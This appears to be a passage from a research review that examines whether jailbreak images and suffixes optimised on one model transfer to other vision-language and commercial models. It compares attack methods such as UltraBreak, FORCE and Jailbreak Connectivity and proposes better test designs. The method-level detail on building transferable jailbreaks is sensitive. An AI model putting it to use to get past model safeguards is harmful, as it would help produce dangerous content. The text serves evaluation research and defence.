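The prediction was never poor for highly similar models, but it ranged from poor to good for dissimilar ones. High similarity thus seems sufficient but not necessary for shared weaknesses. The relation was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters, which Angell and colleagues take as a sign that it strengthens with scale.

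That last claim is based on few comparisons. The 20 models form 380 ordered pairs, but the team averaged the two directions and the similarity measure is symmetric, which leaves at most 190 independent comparisons. Only six models have 14 billion parameters or more, which gives 15 comparisons. Three of those six are successive 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama, so similarities between models in the same family could produce much of the trend.

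An AUROC also measures ranking rather than how often jailbreaks succeed on the target. A target jailbroken by only 50 of the 10,329 inputs could have an AUROC close to 1 if those 50 were the strongest on the source. Most of these jailbreaks were also not optimised against the source model. The result therefore shows that similar models tend to share weaknesses, which is weaker evidence about transferability than a direct measurement would be.

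In a further experiment, the team deliberately changed the similarity through distillation, training a source model to imitate a target's answers to harmless requests. Similarity rose in all three pairs they tested, each made up of models from different families. When Qwen 2.5 14B imitated Gemma 2 27B, for example, it rose from 0.28 to 0.42, or from about 44 to 59 shared neighbours per hundred. Known jailbreaks that were strong on the source became more likely to succeed on the target, as did new ones optimised on the source.

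This is better evidence of a causal link than the comparison of ready-made models, because the team changed only the source model. But the experiment covered only three pairs, and imitation changes other things besides similarity. Similarity rose early in training and then levelled off, but transfer did not follow the same curve. Angell and colleagues suggest that this is because they measured similarity at a single layer.

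### Fine-tuned descendants of a known model

A fine-tuned model starts as a copy of a public model, so the similarity between the two depends less on luck than similarity between unrelated models does. *One Leak Away* (Tan, Wen and colleagues, 2025) studied how text jailbreaks transfer from public models to fine-tuned ones. It took eight public chat models and fine-tuned each for five tasks, such as mathematics and programming. Jailbreak suffixes transferred better to a fine-tuned model when they were made on its original than when they were made on other public models.

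In their main comparison, they tried several attacks on 100 harmful requests. A request counted only if the finished prompt worked on both the source and the target. The figures are success rates in per cent, each averaged over the five fine-tuned versions of one public model. The last column is calculated from the paper's results.

| Attack | Lowest of eight models | Highest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
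| Suffix made on the fine-tuned model itself | 29.6 | 70.2 | 49.8 |
| Suffix made on the public original by the same method | 9.4 | 39.6 | 21.9 |
| Suffix made on a group of models without using the original | 0.6 | 40.2 | 13.1 |
| The team's own method | 62.6 | 89.0 | 75.9 |

On average, suffixes made on the original model were a little under half as successful against the target as suffixes made on the target itself. The team's own method did much better by using other fine-tuned versions of the original to find prompts likely to transfer. An attacker could make such versions by fine-tuning the public model. The 2024 study had similarly used several closely related models to transfer images. The team's method also outperformed suffixes made on the target itself, probably because the ordinary suffix search is weak, so the result doesn't mean that transfer beats direct access. Carlini and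 colleagues had found a similar weakness in an earlier method.

The comparison doesn't include results for the plain requests, so the gain over baseline is unknown. The fine-tuning itself may have weakened the models' refusals.

Tan and colleagues also tested whether the original model's internal vectors can be used to predict which prompts will transfer. A simple classifier trained on vectors from roughly the 15th layer of Llama 2 7B Chat onwards predicted transfer to a fine-tuned model it had not seen with about 75 per cent accuracy or more. How good that accuracy is depends on the share of prompts that transferred. If only a quarter did, as with plain suffixes on the same model in the main comparison, always predicting failure would also be 75 per cent accurate.

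For VLMs, the closest study is *Simulated Ensemble Attack* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025). They optimised images on the 2- and 7-billion-parameter versions of the public model Qwen2-VL and tested them on fine-tuned descendants. Images optimised in the ordinary way rarely transferred. Their own method randomly varies the visual part of the model during optimisation, so that the image has to work on many slightly different versions, and adds instructions for how the model should begin its answer. They report success rates above 86.5 per cent, even on descendants fine-tuned for safety.

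That figure is hard to interpret because the judge checked only for a set opening phrase and the absence of refusal words, not whether the answer was harmful or useful. If the added wording accompanied the image in the test, a model could meet the judge's main condition just by obeying the typed instruction. A text-only baseline would be needed to show what the image contributed. Angell and colleagues found in experiments that weaker judges often count such empty compliance as success and greatly overstate transfer. The test set also included the 50 requests used in the optimisation, since it was the complete AdvBench collection of 520 from which the team had drawn them.

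About half the outputs were toxic on a separate test of toxic continuations, the measure that Qi and colleagues had used across models in 2023. In both tests, toxicity alone does not establish a jailbreak.

Ordinary images failed on these descendants, so a shared ancestor does not guarantee transfer. The amount of later training probably matters. Gupta's soft prompts transferred easily between fine-tuned versions of Llama 3, but those versions had undergone at most 800 training steps, whereas one of the datasets in the Qwen2-VL study held 205,000 examples. In the 2024 tests, too, an image lost its effect as the target went through more training.

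Wang and colleagues also included descendants in which only the language model had changed. If ordinary images also fail on those, a difference between projectors cannot be the reason.

### Where the explanations meet

According to all of these accounts, an attack's success on its surrogate does not make it likely to work on another model unless that model shares the weakness the attack exploits. In all of them, the easiest targets are models closely related to the surrogate, although the conjecture about freedom does not by itself explain why.

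Gupta and colleagues attribute the transfer of text jailbreaks to the shared input, whereas Angell and colleagues attribute it to shared representations. Much of this apparent conflict arises because the two teams used different measures of similarity between models, neighbour lists and cosine similarity. If two models differ only by a rotation, their neighbour lists are identical but the cosine similarity of their vectors is close to zero. A text attack will transfer between these models, but a soft prompt will not. Neighbour lists are therefore the better guide for attacks that each model processes in its own way, and cosine similarity is the better guide for vectors inserted from outside.

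An image jailbreak belongs to the first kind, because every VLM processes the pixels itself, so it is doubtful that low cosine similarity between projectors explains the failures of 2024. Gupta and colleagues also used a similarity measure that ignores rotations, and found high similarity at the projector's output for some groups of VLMs. A fair test of the similarity account would be to check whether image jailbreaks transfer better within those groups, especially if the comparison also included optimised images.

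Huh and colleagues hypothesized in 2024 that models converge on similar representations as they grow. Both 2025 papers cite this hypothesis, and Gupta and colleagues note that convergence could eventually make even representation-space attacks transfer. The conjecture about freedom gives no reason to expect this, since a larger model does not reduce the number of possible images. The VLMs in the 2024 jailbreak study had at most about 13 billion parameters, too few to show whether scale makes these attacks transfer.

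The table lists what each account predicts for image jailbreaks and how far these studies tested it.

| Prediction for VLMs | Follows from | Evidence in these studies |
|---|---|---|
| Images with far fewer adjustable values transfer better | Too much freedom | Mixed results with pixel limits; no test near the freedom of a suffix |
| Transfer increases with the similarity of the VLMs' image representations | Gupta and colleagues | Similarity measured on ordinary pictures only |
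| Neighbour lists predict which VLMs share image jailbreaks | Angell and colleagues | Text models only |
| A surrogate VLM trained to imitate the target gives better transfer | Angell and colleagues | Three pairs of text models |
| Images transfer better between early-fusion models than between adapter-based ones | Gupta and colleagues, if images count as inputs there | One surrogate, with a target that refused almost everything |
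| Images transfer better between larger models | Converging representations | None for images; 15 comparisons of larger text models |

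## 2025 and 2026: new claims of universal, transferable images

The 2024 tests found almost no transfer between unrelated VLMs, but Schaeffer and colleagues warned that a better optimisation method might change the result. Between February 2025 and October 2026, five teams proposed such methods, and each claims that its images work on models that were not used to optimise them. The evidence ranges from a test in which three of four models resisted the images almost completely to a well-controlled test that showed a gain on several small open models.

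### One image made on three models

Rahmatullaev, Druzhinina and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Adversarial Attack on Aligned Multimodal LLMs*, claim that a single image can override the safeguards of several models, including one not used to make it. They optimised images to make a model begin its reply by agreeing, whatever the question. They used four models from different developers and tested transfer by making each image on three of them and trying it on the fourth.

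The requests came from SafeBench, which covers 23 kinds of risk. The 500 questions by Gong and colleagues, discussed below, are a different dataset with the same name. Llama Guard judged each reply without seeing the request. The table gives attack success rates in per cent on the model left out of the optimisation. For comparison, the last two columns give the rates for two text-only attacks: one starts the model's reply with an agreeing phrase, and the other adds a suffix of the kind Zou and colleagues introduced.

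| Model left out | No attack | Image, one wanted phrase | Image, several wanted phrases | Agreeing phrase | Text suffix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi 3.5 Vision | 1.9 | 2.3 | 2.1 | 40.1 | 26.6 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 2.9 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 14.7 | 23.7 |
| Qwen2-VL (2B) | 3.4 | 2.6 | 2.1 | 16.0 | 40.1 |
| LLaVA 1.5 | 18.5 | 31.4 | 32.2 | 45.3 | 33.2 |

On the first three models, the image changed the rate by at most about 2 points, and on Qwen2-VL the rate fell. Only LLaVA 1.5, which had the weakest safeguards to begin with, answered noticeably more requests, a gain of 13 to 14 points. Both text attacks succeeded more often than the image on every model, although the suffix led by only a point on LLaVA. On the models used in the optimisation, the same images succeeded with 24 to 96 per cent of requests.

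The abstract describes transfer to unseen architectures, but the discussion of results reports only a trend for LLaVA. The experiment nearly repeats the 2024 test with groups of eight surrogates, and the result is much the same. It also reproduces, on newer models, the contrast between text and images that Chen and colleagues and Rando and colleagues had found.

Even the gain on LLaVA calls for some caution. Rahmatullaev and colleagues compared Llama Guard with the benchmark's own jury-style procedure on replies to a different attack. For LLaVA, Llama Guard counted 28.9 per cent of replies as successes and the jury counted 38.4 per cent. For Phi, Llama Guard counted more than the jury, 16.1 per cent against 3.8. These disagreements are about as large as the gain, though a difference in strictness between judges does not by itself erase a gain measured with one of them.

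### An image and a text suffix together

*Align is not Enough* alternates between optimising an image and a short text suffix, so that each supports the other. The team ran the optimisation separately on two surrogate models, the 7-billion-parameter versions of LLaVA and MiniGPT-v2. They optimised on 25 AdvBench requests and tested on 100 others. For comparison, they also made suffixes with Zou and colleagues' method and images with Qi and colleagues' method.

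They scored replies in two ways, by looking for refusal phrases and by asking GPT-4 whether the reply fulfilled the request. The choice mattered a great deal. On the two InstructBLIP models, every attack succeeded with 99 or 100 per cent of requests by the first measure and with 26 to 66 per cent by the second. The table gives GPT-4's verdicts, in per cent, for five of the target models:

| Target model | LLaVA as surrogate: suffix / image / both | MiniGPT-v2 as surrogate: suffix / image / both |
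|---|---|---|
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 66 / 64 / 73 | 60 / 65 / 82 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 59 / 58 / 64 | 31 / 38 / 47 |
| LLaVA (13B) | 10 / 24 / 46 | 12 / 19 / 41 |
| Yi-VL (6B) | 37 / 37 / 40 | 40 / 66 / 80 |
| CogVLM | 38 / 34 / 40 | 42 / 30 / 74 |

The combined attack did best in all 20 pairings of surrogate and target in the two transfer tables. Its lead over the better of the two single attacks ranged from 2 to 32 points, and in half the pairings it was 8 points or less.

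Neither table has a row for the plain request without an attack, so the gain over baseline is unknown. It may be much smaller than the success rates, judging by the figures for mPLUG-Owl2. On that model, two suffixes and two images, made on two different surrogates, all scored between 60 and 66 per cent. Four unrelated attacks would be unlikely to score so similarly unless the model answered most of these requests anyway. If it did, transfer would also not be needed to explain the 59 per cent that Niu and colleagues reported for the same model in 2024, with requests from the same collection.

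A further experiment partly separates the effect of the image from that of the text. With LLaVA as the surrogate, the team left out the optimised image and kept the short suffix. The rate fell from 55 to 25 per cent on MiniGPT-v2 and from 64 to 32 per cent on MiniGPT-4, so the image seems to add about 30 points to the short suffix. But the older method's longer suffix reached 50 and 59 per cent on the same two models without an image, so an attacker who already had it would gain only 5 points by switching to the image and short suffix.

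GPT-4o was the only closed target in these tests. The team gave it one to four worked examples of compliance along with the attack, and GPT-4o answered at most 4 per cent of the requests, as judged by GPT-4. The suffix alone had about the same success rate. *Align is not Enough* reports that success falls as target models grow, and suggests that small surrogates represent images and text too simply for attacks on them to transfer to large models.

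### Flat and sharp solutions

Lin, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *FORCE*, first asked why ordinary optimised images transfer so badly. They made images on LLaVA 1.5 and measured how much they could change the image or the model before the attack failed. The loss was close to zero at the finished image but rose steeply around it, and very small changes to the model's weights also broke the attack. Researchers call such a solution sharp, unlike a flat one, where the loss stays low over a wide area.

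To find out what the images relied on, the team then mixed the model's internal features for a jailbreak image with those for an ordinary photograph, one layer at a time. At the 31st layer, the attack still worked when the photograph's features made up 40 per cent of the mixture, but at the 11th it worked only when they made up less than 10 per cent.

In another test they removed coarse or fine detail from the image at different stages of the optimisation. Midway through, the attack depended mainly on coarse structure. Later it also depended on fine detail, which carries less of a picture's meaning. Zou and colleagues had found that the transfer of text suffixes peaked midway and then declined. Late reliance on details specific to the surrogate could explain a similar decline for images.

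FORCE, a method based on this analysis, steers the optimisation towards flatter solutions and weakens excessive fine detail. The table compares its success rates with those of ordinary optimisation on three adapter-based target models and three sets of requests. Figures are percentages, with ordinary optimisation first.

| Target model | MaliciousInstruct | AdvBench | HADES |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.6 | 61.0 → 69.0 | 35.2 → 43.8 | 70.0 → 72.7 |
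| InstructBLIP | 84.0 → 92.0 | 25.6 → 27.9 | 48.7 → 49.2 |
| Idefics3 | 53.0 → 64.0 | 29.8 → 36.0 | 63.1 → 66.0 |

FORCE did better in all nine comparisons, by between half a point and 11 points. The results for ordinary optimisation are more surprising, since judging by results from 2024 it should hardly have transferred. The number of tries probably explains part of this. Lin and colleagues report an average of between 13 and 79 queries per request for these models, which is consistent with a limit of 100.

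A model that sometimes answers a plain request will answer many more when an attacker can ask up to a hundred times. In a separate test, Cui and colleagues found that the same version of LLaVA 1.6 answered 21 per cent of AdvBench requests with no attack. The comparison with ordinary optimisation is fair because both methods had the same number of attempts, and it supports a modest improvement in method. But the table has no figures for requests without an attack, so it does not show how much either kind of image raises the share of requests answered.

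The account of sharpness also explains transfer between versions of one model better than transfer between unrelated models. A flat solution should survive small changes to the surrogate's weights, such as those from a little more training. That fits the 2024 result in which an image gradually lost its effect on later copies of the attacked model. But VLMs from different developers have very different weights, so surviving small changes to one does not guarantee that an image will work on another. If flatter images do transfer between unrelated models, the more likely reason is that flatness goes along with features that many models respond to.

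### UltraBreak on open models

Cui and colleagues provide much better evidence, because they report success rates for the plain requests and for the attack's wording without the image. Their method, UltraBreak, combines the constraint that favours letters and shapes with a looser goal, which rewards replies close in meaning to the wanted answer even if the words differ. They used 50 requests to make one image on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL, then tried that image with every request in the test.

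The targets were five other open models: two further Qwen models, LLaVA 1.6, Kimi-VL and GLM-4.1V. A classifier from HarmBench scored the replies, counting only those that fulfilled the request and not vague or evasive ones. SafeBench here means the 315 questions by Gong and colleagues that remain after removing three advice topics and the questions used in the optimisation. The table gives the average success rate over the five targets, in per cent. The third column shows an earlier attack by another team that also optimises an image and a suffix together.

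| Requests | No attack | Earlier image and suffix | FigStep | UltraBreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeBench | 40.57 | 20.00 | 66.54 | 71.05 |
| AdvBench | 5.96 | 5.19 | – | 52.19 |
| MM-SafetyBench | 35.10 | 21.82 | – | 58.50 |

The gains over baseline are 30, 46 and 23 points. FigStep did almost as well on SafeBench, and better on Kimi-VL and GLM-4.1V, but it used a new image for every question, while UltraBreak used the same image for all of them.

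On the surrogate, the earlier image-and-suffix attack succeeded for 98 per cent of the SafeBench questions, but on the other models it did worse than no attack. Cui and colleagues also recreated an image using the method of Qi and colleagues, and it transferred poorly. That comparison means little, because the image failed even on the surrogate, where the AdvBench success rate was 0.38 per cent with or without it.

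### How much the image adds

UltraBreak also changes the typed request and tells the model how to begin its reply. Cui and colleagues therefore tested the attack's wording without an image. They also made an image to use with the same wording, keeping the looser goal but dropping the constraints on the image's appearance, which is closer to the older kind of optimised image. The table gives the AdvBench results in per cent, with averages calculated from its rows (the paper prints an average of 25.5 for the wording alone).

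| Model | Plain request | Wording alone | With unconstrained image | With UltraBreak image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL (surrogate) | 0.4 | 10.2 | 63.3 | 72.7 |
| Qwen-VL | 1.9 | 10.4 | 27.7 | 71.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.0 | 0.4 | 2.3 | 35.8 |
| LLaVA 1.6 | 21.4 | 91.2 | 80.0 | 92.9 |
| GLM-4.1V | 2.1 | 2.1 | 9.4 | 30.0 |
| Average of the four targets | 6.3 | 26.0 | 29.9 | 57.6 |

The attack succeeded most often on LLaVA 1.6, but the wording alone drew answers to 91 per cent of the requests there, and the image added less than 2 percentage points. On GLM-4.1V the wording had no effect, and the image raised the success rate from 2 to 30 per cent. The image added 35 points on Qwen2.5-VL and 62 on Qwen-VL.

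On SafeBench, the image raised the share of questions answered by 22 percentage points on Qwen-VL, 48 on Qwen2.5-VL and 58 on GLM-4.1V, and lowered it by 4 on LLaVA 1.6. GLM-4.1V answered 46 per cent of the plain questions, but only 8 per cent once the attack's wording was added, perhaps because the wording made the questions look suspicious. Adding the image raised the rate to 66 per cent, which is 58 points higher than with the wording alone but only 20 points higher than with the plain questions.

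The experiment did not test the attack's wording with an ordinary photograph. This control would be useful because some models behave differently when a request comes with any picture at all, as CogVLM did in the FigStep tests. The unconstrained image partly serves as a substitute. UltraBreak's image beat it on all four targets, by 13 to 44 points on AdvBench, so the presence of a picture alone cannot explain the whole effect.

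Two further checks support the result. On a second scale, which rates from 0 to 1 how specific and convincing a reply is, the average AdvBench score rose from 0.02 to 0.55 on Qwen-VL, to 0.27 on Qwen2.5-VL and to 0.19 on GLM-4.1V. When the team changed the phrase the reply should begin with, the success rate on GLM-4.1V stayed between 66 and 72 per cent.

The team chose the smoothing strength after comparing its effect on models that included two of the targets, Qwen-VL and GLM-4.1V, which weakens the claim that the attack was blind to its targets. But the average over those two stayed between 63 and 72 per cent at every strength tried, so this choice cannot have created the transfer.

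UltraBreak also worked with other surrogates, though less well with LLaVA 1.6. Cui and colleagues attribute this to that model's weak safety training. If the text prompt alone is enough to make a surrogate comply, the optimisation has little refusal to overcome, and the resulting image may contain little that would help against a model with stronger safeguards.

### UltraBreak on commercial models

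For closed models, Cui and colleagues used smaller sets of requests. The set for the first three models below left out the most harmful ones, partly so that the providers would not block the team. Figures are in per cent, rounded to whole numbers:

| Model | No attack | Qi's method | Earlier image and suffix | UltraBreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 26 | 22 | 38 | 39 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 28 | 12 | 6 | 42 |
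| Claude 3 Haiku | 6 | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| GPT-5 | 24 | 24 | 24 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 | 20 | 16 | 20 |

On the first three, all small models by their makers' standards, the average rose from 20.00 to 32.26 per cent. The percentages fit a set of about 50 requests, so the gains amount to only five to seven requests on each model. All three scores rose, so chance probably doesn't explain the whole increase. But the wording was not tested alone on these models, and the LLaVA 1.6 results show that wording can have a large effect. On GPT-4.1-nano, the earlier attack scored 37.78 per cent and UltraBreak 38.78, so it is doubtful that UltraBreak's special features matter there.

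Results for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 appear only in an appendix, where the team calls the transfer limited. If the test set there also held 50 requests, UltraBreak drew one more answer from GPT-5 than the plain requests did, and five fewer from Claude Sonnet 4.5. The baselines of 24 and 30 per cent, which may look high for such models, come from different sets than those in the main tables, and nothing suggests that these models would answer a quarter of all AdvBench requests.

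Cui and colleagues attribute the failure to model size. When they used two sizes of Qwen2-VL as surrogates and three sizes of Qwen2.5-VL as targets, transfer generally improved with a larger surrogate and declined with a larger target. They expect attacks built on larger surrogates to transfer to larger targets, but lacked the computing power to test this. But the developers of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 may also have trained them better to refuse or added filters around them, and researchers cannot separate these causes by testing closed models.

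### Learning from the target's answers

The highest success rates against current closed models come from *Jailbreak Connectivity*. Its method searches along a continuous path between two images that already work as jailbreaks. For each target model, small classifiers trained on its responses to earlier images pick out points on the path that should also work on that model. The surrogate was the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, and the requests came mainly from MM-SafetyBench. GPT-6 judged the replies, and the reported success rate is the average of five runs rather than the best one.

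In its transfer test on open models, the team also ran FORCE. On the closed models, they compared their method only with FigStep. These are the average success rates in per cent:

| Target model | Plain question | FORCE | FigStep | Jailbreak Connectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5 (8B) | 5.04 | 66.14 | – | 70.01 |
| Gemma 3 (12B) | 5.18 | 74.62 | – | 78.56 |
| GPT-5.6 | – | – | 17.25 | 41.94 |
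| Gemini 3.1 Pro | – | – | 19.71 | 47.05 |

There are no results for the plain question on the closed models, so the gain over baseline is unknown. However, the mild scenarios in MM-SafetyBench do not explain the averages. Without those five scenarios, which concern politics or legal, financial and health advice, the average would still be 43 per cent on GPT-5.6 and 44 per cent on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

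The main difficulty is whether this counts as transfer. The classifiers need images labelled by whether the target refused and whether it gave a harmful answer. To collect these labels for GPT-5.6, an attacker has to send it many images and record the replies. This is still a black-box attack, and a realistic one for anyone with an account. But the finished images depend partly on the target's replies, so they are not evidence that an image made only on open models works on a closed model the attacker has never queried.

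In the open-model results, removing either classifier lowered success on the two targets by 15 to 31 points, which suggests how much the classifiers contribute, although no variant leaves out both. FORCE, which uses no information about the target, did only about 4 points worse than the full method. Taken at face value, FORCE's scores of 66 and 75 per cent are a much stronger case of transfer without access to the target than anything in the main table by Lin and colleagues, because the plain questions succeeded only 5 per cent of the time.

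There are reasons to be cautious about these results. An image tuned to one model would normally work best on that model, but both methods did better on Gemma 3 than on the surrogate for which they had made the images. On the surrogate, FORCE scored 73 per cent and the team's own method 75 per cent. In one scenario, the team's method succeeded with 36 per cent of requests on the surrogate and 84 per cent on Gemma 3. Images can work better on a target that is easier to jailbreak, but Gemma 3 answered no more plain questions than Qwen3-VL did.

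The ablation raises a similar question. Without the path, success on the surrogate fell from 75 to 29 per cent, even though the two images it connects are already supposed to jailbreak that model. A run with the same typed wording and an ordinary photograph would help show how much of the effect comes from the optimised pixels. Simply adding a picture probably doesn't explain all of it, since two other image attacks reached only 25 to 30 per cent on the same two targets.

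These results also do not show universality, because each image in the transfer tests was used for only one request. The team made universal images in a separate experiment and tried them on 40 new requests. On Qwen3-VL, an average of 34 requests succeeded, compared with 17 for an image made with the method of Qi and colleagues. On InternVL3.5, the average was 22, or 55 per cent, with a standard error of about 8 points because there were so few requests. *Jailbreak Connectivity* reports no test of the universal images on GPT-5.6 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, so it demonstrates the combination of properties in its title only on open models.

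### Reconciling the new results with those of 2024

Most of the apparent conflict with the 2024 findings disappears when ordinary optimisation is considered separately from the newer methods. When later teams tested something close to the old method against a baseline, it usually failed again. The images by Rahmatullaev and colleagues had no effect on three of four unseen models. UltraBreak's unconstrained image succeeded with 63 per cent of AdvBench requests on its surrogate, but on other models it raised the success rate by an average of only 4 percentage points over the wording alone. Ordinary optimisation still does not seem to produce a transferable jailbreak, even with a few more surrogates.

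UltraBreak's results contradict the claim that optimised image jailbreaks cannot transfer between unrelated models, a broader claim than Schaeffer and colleagues made. A single image optimised on Qwen2-VL raised the attack success rate on AdvBench by 28 points for GLM-4.1V, a model from another developer, compared with the same wording and no image. The gain on Qwen2.5-VL was as large, but that model has the same developer as Qwen2-VL and may share its data or training methods. UltraBreak's optimisation also favours images that generalise, which the optimisation used by Schaeffer and colleagues did not.

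It is less certain why the constraints help. Without them, the UltraBreak image looks like noise. When the image must still work after small shifts and rotations, optimisation produces patterns that resemble text, and smoothing makes them clearer. Cui and colleagues argue that VLMs from many developers learn to read text and recognise shapes, so they interpret such patterns similarly. Li and colleagues had explained the transfer of altered recognition in a similar way.

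If so, UltraBreak may owe its success to the same property that lets FigStep work on many models. But UltraBreak's single fixed image cannot spell out hundreds of different requests. Each request is typed as text, and the image could at most supply a general cue to comply. Such an image would fall between an optimised jailbreak and a readable-content one. Cui and colleagues did not test what the target models read in the pattern. One could ask the models to transcribe it, or redraw the text-like shapes by hand and check whether the attack still works.

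The result also fits the conjecture that an unconstrained image gives the optimisation too much freedom. The constraints rule out many images that work only on the surrogate. On SafeBench, they lowered success on the surrogate from 90 to 82 per cent but raised average success on the other models from 52 to 72 per cent. But the same constraints also produce the text-like patterns, so the experiment cannot show whether transfer improved because the optimisation had less freedom or because the images had more readable content.

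The choice of target models may also matter. Schaeffer and colleagues mostly used VLMs built for research, while several of UltraBreak's targets are newer, commercial-quality releases that probably read text in images far better. Cui and colleagues did not test their image on the VLMs from the 2024 study. If it failed on those, a likely reason for its success on the newer models would be that they read better. If it worked, the method would explain why the two studies got different results.

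FORCE is the only one of the five methods that any of the other four teams tested. That test supports the claim that FORCE images can transfer, but it used a different surrogate, different targets and a different judge, so it does not confirm the original figures.

Other researchers still attack one model at a time. *JaiLIP* (2025) optimises images to draw harmful output while keeping them close to the original picture, and evaluates them on MiniGPT-4 and BLIP-2, each with a Vicuna language model. Zimmerman's article about the work, *FIU researchers reveal how altered images can bypass AI safeguards* (June 2026), opens by warning that such a picture could act as a "skeleton key" for a business's AI agent, and reports that the images nearly doubled the number of harmful responses. The warning is fair for a business that runs an open model of this kind, but success on BLIP-2 is no evidence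 that the same picture would work on a different model.

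## How to design a test of transfer

Much of the disagreement over transfer comes from differences in the tests. Teams choose different target models, compare the success rate with different baselines, allow different numbers of tries and use different judges to assess the replies. These choices can determine whether the same attack is reported as a success or a failure.

### Target models in order of distance

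A target model may be nearly identical to the surrogate or have no known features in common with it. The table lists the main cases roughly in order of how much the target differs from the surrogate.

| Target model | What differs from the surrogate | What transfer would show |
|---|---|---|
| Later checkpoint | Some further training | The attack survives small changes to the weights |
| Same parts, new training recipe | The way the parts learned to work together | The attack doesn't depend on one particular projector and set of weights |
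| Next generation of the same family | Data, training and often some parts | The attack may survive a product update |
| Different family | Developer, parts and data | The attack exploits something that separately developed models share |
| Closed system | Unknown, and may include filters | The attack works on a product as its users find it |

This order is only a starting assumption. A company may have built its closed system by lightly training a public model, and that system belongs near the top. A distantly related model with weak safeguards can be easier to jailbreak than a closely related one with strong safeguards. For open models, a team can check the order by measuring how similarly the models represent the same inputs. Angell and colleagues found this measure to be a useful guide for text jailbreaks.

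Closed systems come last partly because testing one means testing the model and its filters together. Jia, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *OmniSafeBench-MM*, measured the effect of filters by adding several to GPT-4o. An attack that hides the request by encoding it succeeded 56.6 per cent of the time with no added filter and 0.3 per cent with one that checks and rewrites harmful answers. Several other filters made almost no difference.

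A single average over all these targets hides which kinds of target an attack works on. Suppose one attack gains 60, 30, 10, 0 and 0 points on five targets, one from each row of the table, and a second gains 20 points on each. Both average 20 points, but the first works only on relatives of the surrogate, while the second also works on an unrelated model and a closed product. The average depends as much on how many close relatives the team included as on the attack.

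Near targets are still worth testing as a control, as in the 2024 study by Schaeffer and colleagues. If an image fails even on a later checkpoint of the attacked model, the optimisation may have gone wrong.

### A worked example

Suppose a team makes one image on a surrogate and tries it on two other models, using the same 300 requests each time. The ASR is in per cent:

| Model | Without the attack | With the attack | Gain in points | Share of the surrogate's gain |
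|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate | 10 | 90 | 80 | 100% |
| Target A | 5 | 45 | 40 | 50% |
| Target B | 80 | 88 | 8 | 10% |

The last column divides each model's gain by the surrogate's:

share retained = (ASR with attack − ASR without, on the target) / (ASR with attack − ASR without, on the surrogate)

Target B has a much higher attack success rate than target A, but the image retained half of its effect on target A and only a tenth on target B.

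The gain may understate the image's effect on target B, though, because target B initially refused only 60 of the 300 requests, so the gain could not have exceeded 20 points. The image produced a net 24 extra answers on target B, or 40 per cent of those refusals. On target A it produced 120 extra answers, or 42 per cent of 285 refusals. By this measure, the image did about equally well on both. The better comparison depends on whether the 60 requests that target B refused were unusually hard cases, which the percentages alone cannot show.

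A cleaner solution is to use only requests that every target model refuses when no attack is used. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) collected 313 such requests for text models in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, after checking that the latest models from the major developers refused them. A team that selects its own requests has to rerun the baseline afterwards, because models' responses vary somewhat at random. Even without an attack, a model will answer some requests that it refused during selection.

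With 300 requests, chance also matters. The 95 per cent interval for an ASR p measured on n requests is roughly

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

For target A this gives 45 per cent, plus or minus about 6 points. Treating the two runs on target B as separate samples gives a gain of 8 points, plus or minus 6, which is barely distinguishable from zero. But both runs used the same requests, so the team can count how many outcomes changed. If 30 requests went from refused to answered and 6 went the other way, the margin narrows to plus or minus about 4 points. Readers can't make this calculation if a paper publishes only the two percentages.

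### Separating the pixels from everything else

Image attacks usually change the wording of the request and add a picture where there was none. Four runs on the same requests can separate these effects. Suppose target A's results break down like this:

| What the model receives | ASR in per cent | Added by this step |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 5 | – |
| The attack's wording, no image | 12 | 7 |
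| The same wording with a blank or random image | 20 | 8 |
| The same wording with the optimised image | 45 | 25 |

Only 25 points of the 40-point gain come from the optimised pixels. The second row is the text-only baseline, which accounted for nearly all of the attack's success on one of Cui and colleagues' targets. Researchers have run the third less often, although it can matter just as much.

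*MMJ-Bench* (Weng, Xu and colleagues, 2024) compared six attacks on six open models with 200 requests, and included both a typed request and a blank image. The table gives its results, in per cent, for images made with Niu and colleagues' method, as scored by the HarmBench classifier. The surrogates were two sizes of MiniGPT-4 and the related MiniGPT-v2. The last column is calculated from the others.

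| Model | Typed request | Blank image | Optimised image | Gain over blank image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.5 | 29.0 | 59.0 | 57.0 | −2.0 |
| LLaVA 1.6 | 27.0 | 31.5 | 30.5 | −1.0 |
| Qwen-VL | 7.0 | 4.5 | 11.0 | 6.5 |
| InstructBLIP | 17.5 | 10.5 | 43.0 | 32.5 |
| MiniGPT-4 (7B) | 30.0 | 60.5 | 51.0 | −9.5 |
| MiniGPT-4 (13B) | 25.0 | 73.5 | 60.0 | −13.5 |
| Average | 22.6 | 39.9 | 42.1 | 2.2 |

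The optimised image seems to add almost 20 points to the average success rate compared with typed requests, but it adds only 2 compared with a blank image. On LLaVA 1.5 and both versions of MiniGPT-4, a blank image alone at least doubled the success rate. Weng and colleagues don't mention this in any of the five findings they draw from their attack results.

The average again hides a large gain on one model. On InstructBLIP, the optimised image gained 32.5 points over a blank one, and the same images made with Qi and colleagues' method, which had little effect on other models, gained 27 to 37 points. This looks like real transfer from MiniGPT-4, and Qi and colleagues had also found the strongest transfer on InstructBLIP. The result needs checking by hand, because few of the successes that Niu and colleagues counted on InstructBLIP were direct answers.

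The results for the last two models suggest a problem with the test itself. Both models were among the surrogates, so the image should have worked best on them, but it did worse than a blank picture. Either the team's version of the attack was weak, or a blank picture leaves these models so unguarded that no other image can do better. In both cases, the near-zero gains on the two LLaVA models are poor evidence about transfer.

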